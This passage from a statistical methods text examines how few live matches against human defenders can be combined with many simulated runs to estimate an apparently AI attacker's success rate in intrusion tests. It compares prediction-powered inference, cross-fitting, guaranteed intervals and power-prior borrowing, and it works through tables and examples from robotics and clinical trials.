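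The extra copies also require more runs. At 50 runs per scenario, four copies in 48 scenarios plus the left-out runs come to 10,200, compared with 3,000 for a single fixed defender. Using 10 runs per scenario reduces the total to 2,040 but slightly lowers the correlation.

A more serious difficulty is that whoever or whatever adjusts each copy must not have seen the three results left out. The evaluator can restart an automatic procedure for each of the four copies, but would need a different developer for each one, because a developer who has watched all 12 matches already knows the results left out.

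The standard error is also harder to justify, because any two copies share most of their training matches, so the 12 gaps are no longer independent. Zrnic and Candès prove that their interval works in large samples if the predictor is stable, meaning that training on a different set of matches hardly changes its predictions. A defender whose instructions are rewritten after nine matches could easily be unstable. Lee and Kim instead require the predictions to approach the true averages as data accumulate, which nine matches cannot ensure either. They also derive a correction for a predictor trained once on all the data, but only for one specific statistical model, so a language-model defender would need its own correction.

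With so few live matches, an evaluator should tune the simulated defender on earlier exercises, if there are any, and freeze its version and settings before seeing the new results. The evaluator can then use the 12 new matches to improve the defender for the next evaluation.

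## Where prediction-powered inference fails with few live matches

In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that their tuned intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". Here, the labelled data are the live matches. The reasoning is that a tuning weight of 0 ignores the simulation, so the best weight cannot do worse than using the live matches alone.

But the evaluator does not know the best weight. It depends on the covariance between live and simulated results, which can only be estimated from matched pairs, so thousands of extra simulated runs do not improve the estimate. The evaluator must therefore use the same 12 live matches to estimate both the average and the weight. In a large sample, the error in the weight is negligible and the claim holds. Mani and colleagues calculated what happens in a small sample.

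### The price of estimating the weight

They studied two ways of tuning. In the single-sample version, the evaluator uses all the matched pairs to set the weight and then uses them again in the estimate. In the cross-fit version, the evaluator splits the pairs into halves, sets the weight on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. (The cross-prediction method of Zrnic and Candès also splits the matches, but to adjust the simulated defender.)

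For the cross-fit version with unlimited simulated scenarios, the variance is

live-only variance − gain + loss + a small term for the link between the halves.

The gain from tuning is Cov(Y, f)² / (n × Var(f)). The loss is the mean squared error of the estimated covariance, divided by the same n × Var(f). Tuning therefore makes the estimate worse whenever that error exceeds the squared covariance. Large-sample theory leaves out the loss because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n², faster than the gain, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

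If the live and simulated results follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution, the small term is zero and the variance, as a multiple of the live-only variance, is

1 + 1/(m − 1) − ρ² × (m − 2)/(m − 1),

where ρ is the correlation and m is the number of pairs used to set each weight: n for the single-sample version and n/2 for the cross-fit one. This is below 1 only if the correlation, positive or negative, is larger in size than 1/√(m − 2).

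| Live matches | Correlation needed, single-sample | Correlation needed, cross-fit | Added variance if correlation is 0, single-sample | Added variance if correlation is 0, cross-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 20% | 50% |
| 12 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 9% | 20% |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 3% | 7% |
| 60 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 2% | 3% |

With six matches, cross-fitting would need a correlation above 1 to help, which is impossible. With 12, it needs a correlation of 0.50, which is about the highest that win-or-lose results are likely to allow.

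A limited number of simulated scenarios raises the threshold further. For the single-sample version with 48 simulated-only scenarios, as in the running example, it is 0.35 instead of 0.32. If the true correlation is 0.47, tuning then lowers the variance by about 7%, whereas the best weight, if it were known, would lower it by 18%. With tuning, the simulated runs are worth less than one extra live match, compared with between two and three at the best weight. Even at the observed correlation of 0.59, tuning makes them worth about two extra matches, compared with between four and five at the best weight.

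Researchers who use control variates in computer simulation have long known about this problem. Mani and colleagues point out that Lavenberg and Welch published an inflation factor in 1981 that gives the same threshold for the single-sample version.

### Win-or-lose results

Mani and colleagues also derived the exact cross-fit variance for any distribution, so the formula covers live matches, whose results are wins and losses rather than normally distributed scores. To use it in an intrusion test, the evaluator would have to assume three numbers: how often the attacker wins in simulation, how often a simulated win goes with a live win, and how often a simulated loss goes with a live loss. Depending on these numbers, it is best to use live data alone, give the simulation full weight, or tune its weight. In the paper's example with yes-or-no predictions, no method was best across the whole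 range they considered plausible when there were 20 labelled cases, but tuning was best throughout when there were 50.

The general formula also applies when the prediction is the attacker's share of wins in 50 simulated runs rather than a yes or no. In the earlier example, the simulator is perfect and the chances of winning follow a beta distribution. With unlimited simulated scenarios, the best weight would lower the variance by 26% compared with using live matches alone. Choosing the weight by cross-fitting lowers the variance by 20% with 30 live matches and by 8% with 12, but raises it by 23% with 6, so an evaluator with six matches would do better to ignore the simulator than to tune its weight this way.

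Real data can require more labelled cases than the Gaussian thresholds suggest. Mani and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from a set of protein-structure predictions, where the correlation between predictions and true labels was 0.81. The tuned estimate needed at least 10 labelled cases to beat the labels alone in the single-sample version and 20 in the cross-fit version, whereas the Gaussian thresholds were 4 and 8. On a set of galaxy images, the two versions needed at least 6 and 12 cases. The Gaussian thresholds are therefore a rough guide for yes-or-no results, since they were slightly too strict in the beta example and much too lenient for the proteins.

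### Checking the threshold with 12 pairs

With 12 matches, an evaluator can't reliably check whether the correlation is high enough before deciding to tune. The observed correlation of 0.59 exceeds both thresholds for 12 matches, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be far below 0.32.

Even if the simulated results were unrelated to the live ones, 12 pairs would show a correlation stronger than 0.32, positive or negative, by chance about a third of the time. The evaluator would need about 22 pairs with an observed correlation of 0.59, or about 37 pairs with an observed correlation of 0.47, to put the lower end of the interval above the single-sample threshold.

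Splitting the pairs makes the weight even less stable. Suppose one half of the running example contains wins in scenarios with simulated shares of 0.9 and 0.8 and losses at 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The other half contains wins at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 and losses at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. If the spread of the simulated shares is computed over all 12 pairs, the first half gives a weight of about 2.3 and the second gives exactly 0, because its winning and losing scenarios have the same average share. The cross-fit estimate is 0.36.

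Swapping a few scenarios between the halves could give the first half wins at 0.9 and 0.8 and losses at 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The weights would then be 1.4 and 1.3, and the estimate would rise to 0.47 because of the split alone. Averaging over many random splits would remove this source of chance, but each weight would still be estimated from six matches.

### A fixed weight, a tuned weight or no simulation

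The evaluator can choose the weight before the live matches instead of estimating it. The final estimate is then unbiased, but the weight may not lower its variance. The next table compares the choices for 12 live matches and 48 simulated-only scenarios, using the spreads of live and simulated results from the running example. Each figure is the change in variance compared with using the live matches alone. The tuned column uses the single-sample version and the Gaussian formula.

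| True correlation | Weight fixed at 0.5 | Weight fixed at 1 | Tuned weight | Best weight, if known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | +20% | +53% | +2% | −7% |
| 0 | +6% | +26% | +8% | 0% |
| 0.2 | −3% | +7% | +6% | −3% |
| 0.4 | −12% | −11% | −2% | −13% |
| 0.6 | −21% | −29% | −16% | −29% |

A fixed weight of 0.5 does better than the tuned weight at every correlation from 0 to about 0.7. Halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 halves the benefit of the correlation but cuts the added noise to a quarter, so a moderate weight loses little precision whether the simulator is good or useless. Tuning is clearly safer only if the correlation may be negative.

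A natural starting point for the fixed weight is 1/(1 + n/k), or 0.8 with 12 pairs and 48 other scenarios. This weight is best if a scenario with a simulated share 10 points higher also has a live success rate 10 points higher. An evaluator who expects the live rate to rise by only about 6 points would choose 0.5. Evidence for either expectation has to come from earlier attackers or exercises. If there is none, and simulated and live results might be negatively correlated, it is better to use the live matches alone.

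The choice of weight changes the running example's estimate little compared with its standard error of 0.13 to 0.15. A weight of 0.5, for example, gives 0.435, about halfway between the live-only and tuned estimates. But an evaluator who tried every option and published the most convenient estimate would still be choosing the result.

### Why the intervals come out too narrow

The single-sample version has a second fault, which affects the interval more than the estimate. The usual standard error is calculated as if the evaluator had fixed the tuned weight in advance. With unlimited simulated scenarios, the estimated variance is then the live-only variance multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation observed in the matched pairs. Mani and colleagues note that because r² is never negative, the interval is never wider than the live-only one, however poor the simulator.

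Suppose the true correlation is 0. In 12 pairs of normally distributed results, r² would still average about 1/11, so the formula would report a variance about 9% below the live-only figure when the true variance is 9% above it. The formula understates the variance because the evaluator chose the weight that made these 12 matches look most consistent and then measured their consistency on the same matches.

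On the protein data, single-sample intervals from 20 labelled cases contained the true value only 87% of the time, even with the correlation of 0.81. They missed it more often than intervals from the labels alone or from cross-fitting did. When Mani and colleagues worsened the predictions, lowering the correlation to 0.48, the cross-fit intervals widened enough to be as reliable as the labels-only intervals, but the single-sample intervals did not.

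The single-sample estimate is also slightly biased unless the data are normally distributed. In the beta example with 12 matches, the bias is below one percentage point, too small to matter. In the experiments, the single-sample estimate usually had a lower mean squared error than the cross-fit estimate. An evaluator who wants only a point estimate may therefore prefer it, but should not report its standard interval with it.

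With a fixed weight, the standard error doesn't need this correction, but with 12 matches the interval still needs the larger multiplier from Student's t distribution (2.2 instead of 1.96). A weight of 0.5 gives an interval of about 0.14 to 0.73.

### Intervals valid at any sample size

Even this interval is approximate, because it assumes that the average of 12 results is roughly normally distributed. Some methods, such as the exact binomial interval for the live matches alone, guarantee their stated reliability with any number of matches. For 5 wins in 12, that interval runs from 0.15 to 0.72. The Wilson interval of 0.19 to 0.68 is narrower but has no such guarantee.

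The exact binomial method requires every result to be 0 or 1. Once the evaluator subtracts a simulated share from each live result, the gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the method no longer applies. The simplest replacement, Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the range of possible values. With 12 live matches, its 95% interval extends 39 percentage points either side of the live average. The gap's range is twice as wide, so the interval for the average gap extends 78 points either side, which covers every possible success rate.

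Badithela and colleagues used a tighter method based on betting. For each candidate average, a hypothetical gambler bets that the results will differ from it. If the candidate is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The 95% interval contains the candidates against which the stake never grows 20-fold. The size of each bet depends on the spread of earlier results, so consistent results make the interval narrower. With only a dozen results, the gambler has few chances to build up the stake, so the method is better suited to larger samples.

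In the robot study, the guarantee made the interval about a third wider, even with 60 real trials. The 90% interval from the real trials alone was 0.187 wide on average, while the textbook formula, applied to the reported variance, would give about 0.14. An evaluator may find a firm guarantee worth the extra width if the result will decide whether a developer releases a model.

### The robot study

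Badithela and colleagues tested their method, SureSim, on a problem with the same structure as an intrusion test. They wanted to estimate a robot arm's average score at picking up objects and placing them on a plate or in a box, across many kinds of object. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a digital model of each from a photograph. Each analysis used 60 matched pairs, and they averaged the savings over 100 random draws.

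The first tests used a control program trained only to move a tomato onto a plate, and later tests used a general-purpose robot model fine-tuned on seven objects. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success.

| Test | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of gaps | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato program, varied objects | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
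| General model, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| General model, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

SureSim gives the simulation full weight, so in a large sample the saving would depend on how much smaller the variance of the gaps is than the variance of the real scores. The saving would then be 48% in the first test and 35% in the second. The actual savings were not much more than half as large, probably because of the guaranteed intervals.

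The last two tests used the same robot model and simulator, but only one included the fourth starting position, which was harder than the other three. Without it, the robot succeeded almost every time, which left the simulator little variation to predict, and subtracting the simulated scores doubled the variance. The correlation between simulated and real scores therefore depends on the set of scenarios as well as the simulator. An evaluator who drops the hardest scenarios, or tests a much stronger attacker on the old ones, could lose the benefit of a simulator that worked well before.

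Rare successes cause the same problem. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen and colleagues tested the method on skin images, 1.8% of which showed melanoma. Their best image model was fairly good at ranking images by risk, but its predictions explained less than 5% of the variance in the labels. Using those predictions reduced the number of confirmed diagnoses needed from 1,334 to 1,296. If an attacker almost never beat people, a simulator would similarly do little to reduce the number of live matches needed, even if it ranked the scenarios well.

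Badithela and colleagues also tested the control-variate interval of Luo and colleagues, which estimates its weight from the data. They could not check its reliability in the real trials because the robot's true average was unknown. Instead, they used one simulator setting as a stand-in for reality, with 100 matched pairs and a correlation of about 0.97. They then compared the intervals with results from 400 held-out cases. The control-variate intervals contained the stand-in truth less often as the number of simulated trials grew, and their coverage fell short of the stated confidence level.

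Tests on synthetic data with a known average gave the same result. In exactly the settings where the control-variate intervals were narrower than SureSim's, they contained the true average less often than stated. An evaluator comparing only widths would have mistaken them for an improvement. SureSim's intervals contained the true average at least as often as stated in every setting.

One proposed hedge for evaluators who are unsure of the simulator gives three-quarters of the allowed error rate to the interval that uses simulation and one-quarter to an interval from live matches alone. This reduces the harm from a poor simulator. In the test where simulated and live results were uncorrelated, no version of the method, including this one, did better than live matches alone.

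### What carries over to human opponents

The guarantee carries over because it does not depend on what produces the scores. It requires only that scores stay between fixed limits, that the evaluator draws the scenarios independently from the stated population, and that the evaluator fairly chooses which ones get live matches.

The savings are less likely to carry over to an evaluator with only one win-or-lose match per scenario. For the tomato program, Badithela and colleagues averaged five real trials per object, at different starting positions, and used a graded score. Both steps reduce the effect of chance on the real result and raise its correlation with the simulated one. Their other tests used single real trials but still graded the score.

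People also react to the attacker, unlike objects on a table. If a team notices the attacker's habits halfway through a match and changes its defence, the live success rate should reflect that. Such changes probably lower the correlation between live results and runs against software, but they don't bias the estimate.

Learning between matches is a more serious problem. Suppose the attacker wins 50% of matches against teams that know nothing about it. After six matches, those teams tell the remaining six about the attacker, and its chance of winning each later match falls to 30%. The live average would be about 40%, ten points below the rate against uninformed teams. The simulated defender is unaffected by what the teams tell each other, so PPI cannot correct the error, and even an interval with a perfect coverage guarantee would be centred on the wrong quantity. The evaluator has to prevent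 this by running the matches at the same time or keeping the teams from talking until the last match is over.

The robot study took its extra simulated objects from a separate digital library, because no large collection of real objects with matching models exists. The researchers filtered out unsuitable objects and assumed that the rest came from the same population as the real ones. But the general model's average simulated score in the four-position test was 0.82 on the matched objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. If that gap reflects a real difference between the two sets of objects rather than chance, it biases the PPI estimate. An evaluator can avoid this problem by drawing the live matches at random from the simulated scenarios.

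### Planning formulas and filtering

An evaluator may want to calculate how many matches a study needs before booking any teams. Chen and colleagues derived formulas for this and checked them against 1,000 simulated studies in each setting. The formulas generally matched the simulations closely, but they report noticeable departures with fewer than 20 labelled cases. For normally distributed results, the formula was least accurate below about 25 cases.

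The formula can overstate a study's power, which is the more dangerous kind of error. It did so by about 10% with yes-or-no results, 20 labelled cases and predictions that were right 95% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the estimated variance, which is unstable in so small a sample. The error was larger when results were strongly skewed and cases were few, with predicted and actual power differing by up to 14 percentage points.

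The smallest tests used 15 cases, so a plan for 12 live matches lies outside the tested range. The evaluator can check such a plan by assuming plausible success rates for each scenario, simulating the whole study a few thousand times, and counting how often the planned interval contains the assumed true value. This takes an afternoon and also tests the choice of weight.

A recent refinement aims to get more from the same predictions. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, observe that a predictor may be good for some cases and misleading for others, so the two can cancel out when all cases share a single weight. In their example, predictions rise with the true value in half of the cases and fall with it in the other half. The overall correlation is 0, so the best single weight is also 0 and ordinary tuning gains nothing. Using the predictions from only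 one half lowers the variance by up to 16%.

The same could happen in an intrusion test if the software defended busy networks much as people do and quiet ones in the opposite way. The evaluator would use the simulated shares for the busy networks and set them to zero for the quiet ones, in both matched and simulated-only scenarios. The estimate stays unbiased under any such rule that the evaluator fixes in advance.

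Xu and Sun use the data to choose which cases to keep. They prove that this improves on earlier versions of PPI in large samples and report gains in finite samples, especially when the quality of the predictions varies. With 12 live matches, though, this choice would be one more thing to estimate from too few pairs to estimate even a single weight reliably. If earlier exercises had shown where the simulated defender goes wrong, an evaluator could still use the idea by writing down the rule for which cases to keep before the first match.

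## Discounting simulated runs with a power prior

With a dozen matched pairs, an evaluator using PPI can hardly tell how much weight to give the simulated results. A power prior lets the evaluator set that weight by choosing how many live matches the simulated runs should count as. It needs only the total wins and losses in each kind of trial, not matched pairs. But it pulls the estimate toward the simulated success rate, so if that rate is wrong, part of the bias remains in the estimate.

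### The power prior for wins and losses

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is known about a quantity before the study. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood (the probability of the observed data at each possible value of the quantity) and rescaling gives the updated distribution, called the posterior. In 2000, Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the power prior for studies that can draw on older data. They raised the likelihood of the older data to a power between 0 and 1, called the discount a0, and used the result as the prior for the new data.

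Let s0 and f0 be the attacker's successes and failures in simulation, and s and f its successes and failures in live matches. If the attacker's success rate is p, the likelihood of the simulated results is proportional to p^s0 × (1 − p)^f0. Raising this to the power a0 multiplies both exponents by a0, so each simulated run counts as a fraction a0 of a live match. If the evaluator otherwise treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a flat prior), the posterior is

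Beta(1 + a0·s0 + s, 1 + a0·f0 + f).

The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of its two parameters. In the running example, s0 is 1,838, f0 is 1,162, s is 5 and f is 7. With a discount of 1/300, the simulated runs add 6.1 wins and 3.9 losses, and the posterior mean is 12.1/24, or 0.51. The last column of the table gives the 95% credible interval, which contains the live success rate with 95% probability if the prior is right.

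| Simulated runs count as | Discount a0 | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 live matches | 0 | 0.43 | 0.19 to 0.68 |
| 10 live matches | 0.0033 | 0.51 | 0.31 to 0.70 |
| 60 live matches | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.46 to 0.69 |
| 3,000 live matches | 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.63 |

Without borrowing, the mean is 0.43 instead of 5/12 because the flat prior adds one win and one loss.

As with simple pooling, full borrowing gives too narrow an interval even when the simulator is unbiased, because it treats runs in the same scenario as independent. The 3,000 runs carry only about as much information about the average as 260 independent runs, so a discount above about 0.09 overstates the information they provide.

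### How the bias carries over

If every simulated share were 0.1 higher, the PPI estimate would stay at 0.45, but the power prior's estimate would rise from 0.51 to 0.55 when the simulated runs count as much as 10 live matches, and from 0.58 to 0.66 when they count as much as 60. Because the power prior uses only totals, it also doesn't adjust for the evidence that the 12 scenarios drawn for live matches were slightly harder for the attacker than the rest.

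The next table gives the root mean squared error with 12 live matches, treating the simulated rate as known to be 0.613. The live-only column uses the share of matches the attacker wins, without the flat prior, and the two borrowing columns use the posterior mean.

| Live success rate | Bias | Error, live matches only | Error, borrowing worth 10 matches | Error, borrowing worth 60 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
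| 0.613 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.513 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.413 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.313 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.213 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

If the simulated runs count as 10 live matches, including them gives a lower error than using the live matches alone until the bias reaches about 0.25. If they count as 60 matches, the limit is about 0.17, and for the simulated average by itself it is 0.14. Beyond these limits, the error keeps growing with the bias because a fixed discount stays the same however much the two kinds of trial disagree.

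Borrowing from biased simulated runs harms the credible intervals more than the estimates. At a bias of 0.20, the interval still contains the true rate in about 93% of repetitions when the simulated runs count as 10 matches, but in fewer than 2% when they count as 60.

### Choosing a fixed discount

The simplest way to choose a discount is to decide how many live matches the simulated runs should count as. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a review of borrowing methods, gives the effective sample size of a power prior as approximately a0 × n0, where a0 is the discount and n0 is the number of older observations. An evaluator who wants 3,000 simulated runs to count as 10 live matches therefore sets a0 to 10/3,000.

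The evaluator should fix the number of borrowed matches rather than the discount. With a discount of 0.0033, increasing the simulated runs from 3,000 to 30,000 would raise the borrowed information from 10 matches to 100, even though the software would imitate people no better. The number of live matches is a natural upper limit, since it keeps the simulated results from outweighing the live ones. In the running example, borrowing 12 matches' worth of information gives an estimate of 0.51.

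The evaluator can also derive the discount from a stated belief about the gap. Shen, Psioda and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, use a model in which the averages behind the old and new data both vary around a common mean with variance v. If v is fixed, the model gives the same answer as a power prior with

a0 = 1 / (1 + 2v × n0/σ0²),

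where σ0² is the variance of a single older observation. The difference between the two averages has variance 2v, so an evaluator can replace 2v with g², where g is the standard deviation of the believed gap. The number of borrowed matches is then

a0 × n0 = 1 / (1/n0 + g²/σ0²).

For win-or-lose results with a simulated rate of 0.613, σ0² is about 0.237.

| Believed size of the gap, g | Discount a0 | Live matches borrowed | Estimate in the running example |
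|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.031 | 92 | 0.59 |
| 0.10 | 0.0078 | 24 | 0.54 |
| 0.15 | 0.0035 | 10.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 0.0020 | 6 | 0.48 |

Borrowing the equivalent of 10 matches therefore amounts to believing that the simulated and live rates typically differ by about 15 percentage points, and borrowing 60 implies a difference of about 6. The formula is exact only for normally distributed data. It also assumes that the software is as likely to be too hard for the attacker as too easy. An evaluator who has reason to think the software is easier to beat should also shift the prior downward, because giving the simulated runs less weight would still leave them pulling the estimate upward.

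Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best fixed discount for a gap of known size. He scores each discount by its log-loss, which penalises an analysis for giving a low probability to results that then occur. For a single success rate, his optimum is

a0 = 1 / (2 × n0 × D + 1).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the old and new success rates are. When the gap between them is modest, D is roughly gap²/(2σ0²), so the formula nearly matches the one for a believed gap.

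Any gap between the simulated and live rates limits how much the simulated runs can usefully add to the live data. With a simulated rate of 0.613 and a live rate of 0.413, the limit is equivalent to about 6 live matches. Even a thousand times as many simulated runs would not raise it, because the optimal weight on each run shrinks as their number grows.

Reznik also compares discounting all the older data with keeping a subset of the same effective size at full weight. Discounting is better because it keeps the stable average of all 3,000 runs while giving them the total weight of 10 matches. If 10 runs were picked instead, their average would vary by chance depending on which ones were picked.

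He measures the penalty in nats (an average difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in the probability given to the data). In one exact calculation, 1,000 older observations had a success rate of 30% and 4,096 new ones had a rate of 50%. The penalty was 67.4 nats when the older data were used in full and 3.2 at the best discount. The large-sample formula in his paper gives a penalty of about 3.9 nats for ignoring the older data. Compared with ignoring them, the best discount reduced the penalty by less than one nat, while using them in full increased it by more than 60.

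Reznik concludes that an order-of-magnitude estimate of the divergence is enough, but by his formula it is safer to overestimate the divergence than to underestimate it. A discount factor ten times too large loses 3.3 nats, compared with 0.7 for one ten times too small. Because the divergence grows with the square of the gap, a threefold error in the gap has almost the same effect as a tenfold error in the divergence. An evaluator who expected a gap of 5 points when the real one was 15 would borrow 92 matches instead of about 10.

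The best discount for predicting results may not be the best for estimating a success rate, and Reznik leaves estimation for later work. His main checks also used far more than 12 new observations. But for rates of 30% and 50%, he found that the best amount to borrow was 6 observations whether he already had 8 new ones or 512, so the limit is probably a reasonable guide for a small study too.

### Discounts that respond to the live results

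An evaluator with no firm belief about the gap may want the data to set the discount. The normalized power prior treats a0 as unknown and gives it a prior of its own, π(a0). For wins and losses, the joint prior for the success rate and the discount is

[p^(a0·s0) × (1 − p)^(a0·f0) / c(a0)] × π(a0),

where c(a0) rescales the part in brackets so that it is a proper probability distribution for every a0. Without c(a0), a prior meant to be neutral about the discount could favour some values merely because of the size of the simulated data set. After the live matches, the discounts that gave the observed result a higher probability gain weight.

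Twelve live matches provide little evidence about how much to discount the simulated runs. If the evaluator borrows nothing, the model gives 5 wins in 12 a probability of about 8%. Full borrowing gives it 9%, and the best discount, which counts the simulated runs as about 9 matches, gives it 11%. A flat prior on a0 between 0 and 1 puts 98% of its weight on borrowing more than 60 matches, and the data do little to change that. The average a0 stays near 0.5 and the estimate is 0.61, the same as with full pooling, so this seemingly neutral prior removes almost none of the bias here.

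Empirical Bayes instead uses the single discount that gives the observed result the highest probability. In the running example, this yields an estimate of 0.50. But it treats the best discount as known, even though the data support it only slightly more than the alternatives.

Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved what happens to the discount as both data sets grow in a fixed ratio. Their results cover generalized linear models, a family that includes ordinary and logistic regression as well as simple success rates. If there is any fixed difference between the old and new data, the posterior for a0 concentrates at zero. If the two data sets agree perfectly, it does not concentrate at one. For a simple success rate, it instead approaches a distribution proportional to

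√(r·a0 / (r·a0 + 1)) × π(a0),

where r is the number of older observations per new one. With equal amounts of data and a flat prior, the average discount would rise only from 0.50 to about 0.58, however much data in perfect agreement the evaluator collected. With 250 simulated runs per live match, as in the running example, it would hardly move from 0.50.

The discount's fall to zero as conflicting data accumulate is less worrying than its failure to approach one when the data agree, which wastes good information. Reznik points out that the optimal discount also falls to zero under conflict, while the number of borrowed observations settles at a limit. Twelve live matches are also far fewer than the large samples in the proof, and the more pressing danger with so few is that the discount stays too high.

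To address this, Shen and colleagues choose the prior on a0 to suit two hypothetical cases, one where the old and new data agree and one where they differ by the most the analyst would tolerate. They select the beta distribution with the lowest weighted average error over the two cases, which is often quite different from a flat prior. A simpler precaution is to limit the borrowing. If the evaluator spreads the prior evenly from 0 to 12 borrowed matches, the estimate in the running example is 0.48.

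A robust mixture prior combines two complete priors instead of averaging over many discounts:

prior = w × (prior from simulated runs) + (1 − w) × (vague prior).

The weight w is the evaluator's initial probability that the simulated results apply to live matches. The live results update it according to how well each prior predicted them:

new weight = w × m1 / (w × m1 + (1 − w) × m0),

where m1 and m0 are the probabilities that the simulated and vague priors gave the live result in advance. In the running example, these are 9.0% and 7.7%. A starting weight of 50% therefore rises to only 54%, and the estimate is 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.64. The posterior has a narrow peak near 0.61 on top of a broad hump around 0.43, so 0.53 is a compromise between two quite different accounts of the live success rate.

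The mixture does respond to strong conflict. The weight on the simulated prior would fall from 50% to 11% with 3 wins in 12, and to 0.3% with 1 win in 12.

In medicine, the informative half of the mixture is often a meta-analytic predictive (MAP) prior, which gives the method its other name, robust MAP. The analyst assumes that the true rates in several earlier studies and the new one come from a common distribution, estimates from the earlier studies how widely the rates vary, and uses that to predict the rate in the new study. An evaluator could treat runs against a script, a trained policy and a language-model agent as three earlier studies. But the differences between the three programs do not show how much human defenders differ from them. If all three programs left the network exposed in the same way and human defenders did not, the three rates would agree closely and the MAP prior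 would be tightly concentrated around the wrong rate.

The commensurate prior assumes that the live rate follows a normal distribution centred on the simulated rate, usually after both are converted to log odds. The distribution's precision, one divided by its variance, controls the borrowing, or how much the simulated runs influence the live estimate. The precision has its own prior, typically with one part that favours strong borrowing and another that allows a wide range of values. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) describes related models that treat the historical rate as the current rate plus a bias. A prior on the bias pulls small values strongly toward zero but leaves large ones in place.

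With only one simulated defender, the data provide a single noisy comparison between the simulated and live averages. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) note in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that power priors, commensurate priors and hierarchical models can be made equivalent when there is one outside source, so switching between them adds no information about the bias. To learn more, the evaluator has to model the gap between simulated and live results across scenarios.

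### False positives when the rates differ slightly

Many evaluations end in a decision, such as whether an attacker's success rate exceeds a limit. Borrowing can make false positives much more common, meaning that the evaluation more often concludes that the rate exceeds the limit when it doesn't.

*A Bayesian Hybrid Design with Borrowing from Historical Study* (Lu, Toso and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect for early cancer trials. Each simulated trial had 45 patients on a new drug combination and 45 on the standard treatment. The analysis could also borrow data from 180 earlier patients on the standard treatment, of whom 30% had tumours that responded. The researchers set the decision rule to give 10% false positives if the current standard-treatment group also had a 30% response rate. They then varied that group's response rate and ran 100,000 simulated trials at each value.

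They compared a fixed discount with a dynamic one that fell as the difference between the two standard-treatment groups grew. A third version also stopped all borrowing if the observed response rates differed by more than 10 percentage points. The ranges in the table cover borrowing limits from 45 to 180 patients.

| Current response rate, standard treatment | False positives, fixed discount | False positives, dynamic discount | False positives, dynamic discount with gate |
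|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3–5% | 7–9% | 9–10% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 35% | 17–24% | 13–18% | 13–16% |
| 40% | 27–44% | 17–25% | 15–21% |
| 45% | 38–64% | 17–25% | 13–17% |

When current patients on the standard treatment do better than earlier ones, borrowing pulls down the estimate for that treatment and makes the new combination look better than it is. Under a fixed discount, a mismatch of 5 points roughly doubled the false positives. With 45 patients, the standard error of the response rate is about 7 points, so the trial could not reliably reveal such a mismatch.

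Dynamic borrowing gives up some power in return for this protection. When the historical and current rates agreed, a fixed discount detected a real 20-point improvement in 89–93% of trials, and a dynamic one in 83–88%. When the current rate was 20%, below the historical rate, the dynamic discount did better, detecting the improvement in 75–78% of trials compared with 66–74% for the fixed one.

The gate would be less useful with 12 live matches. In the running example, the simulated and live rates differ by 19.6 points, so a 10-point gate would stop all borrowing. But it would also stop borrowing from an unbiased simulator more than half the time, because the live average often moves by more than 10 points by chance.

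### The dispute over strict error control

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved that in many common settings, including one-sided tests of a single success rate, an evaluator cannot gain power from the simulated runs while raising the bar for a positive finding enough to return false positives to their planned rate.

The simulated results are fixed before the live matches begin, so any decision rule that uses them is still a rule about which live results count as positive. For a success rate, the best such rule is to require a minimum number of wins. This rule is uniformly most powerful, meaning that no other rule with the same limit on false positives is more likely to detect a higher rate, whatever that rate is. A rule that borrows from the simulated runs can match its power but not exceed it. The proof also applies to dynamic borrowing, because the amount borrowed depends only on the fixed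 simulated data and the live result.

Their example is a trial of 40 children that tests whether more than 20% respond to a treatment. The analysis can borrow data from 40 adults, 12 of whom responded. The table gives the number of responses each analysis needs for a positive finding at 95% posterior probability. The last two columns follow from the binomial distribution.

| Analysis | Responses needed | False positives if the true rate is 20% | Power if the true rate is 30% |
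|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4% | 42% |
| Fixed discount of 0.5, or robust mixture | 12 | 9% | 56% |
| Discount chosen by empirical Bayes | 11 | 16% | 69% |

Borrowing raises the power only by lowering the number of responses needed. A trial without adult data would have the same power and false-positive rate if it required 11 responses. When the researchers raised the required posterior probability to bring false positives back below 5%, every method in the table again needed 13.

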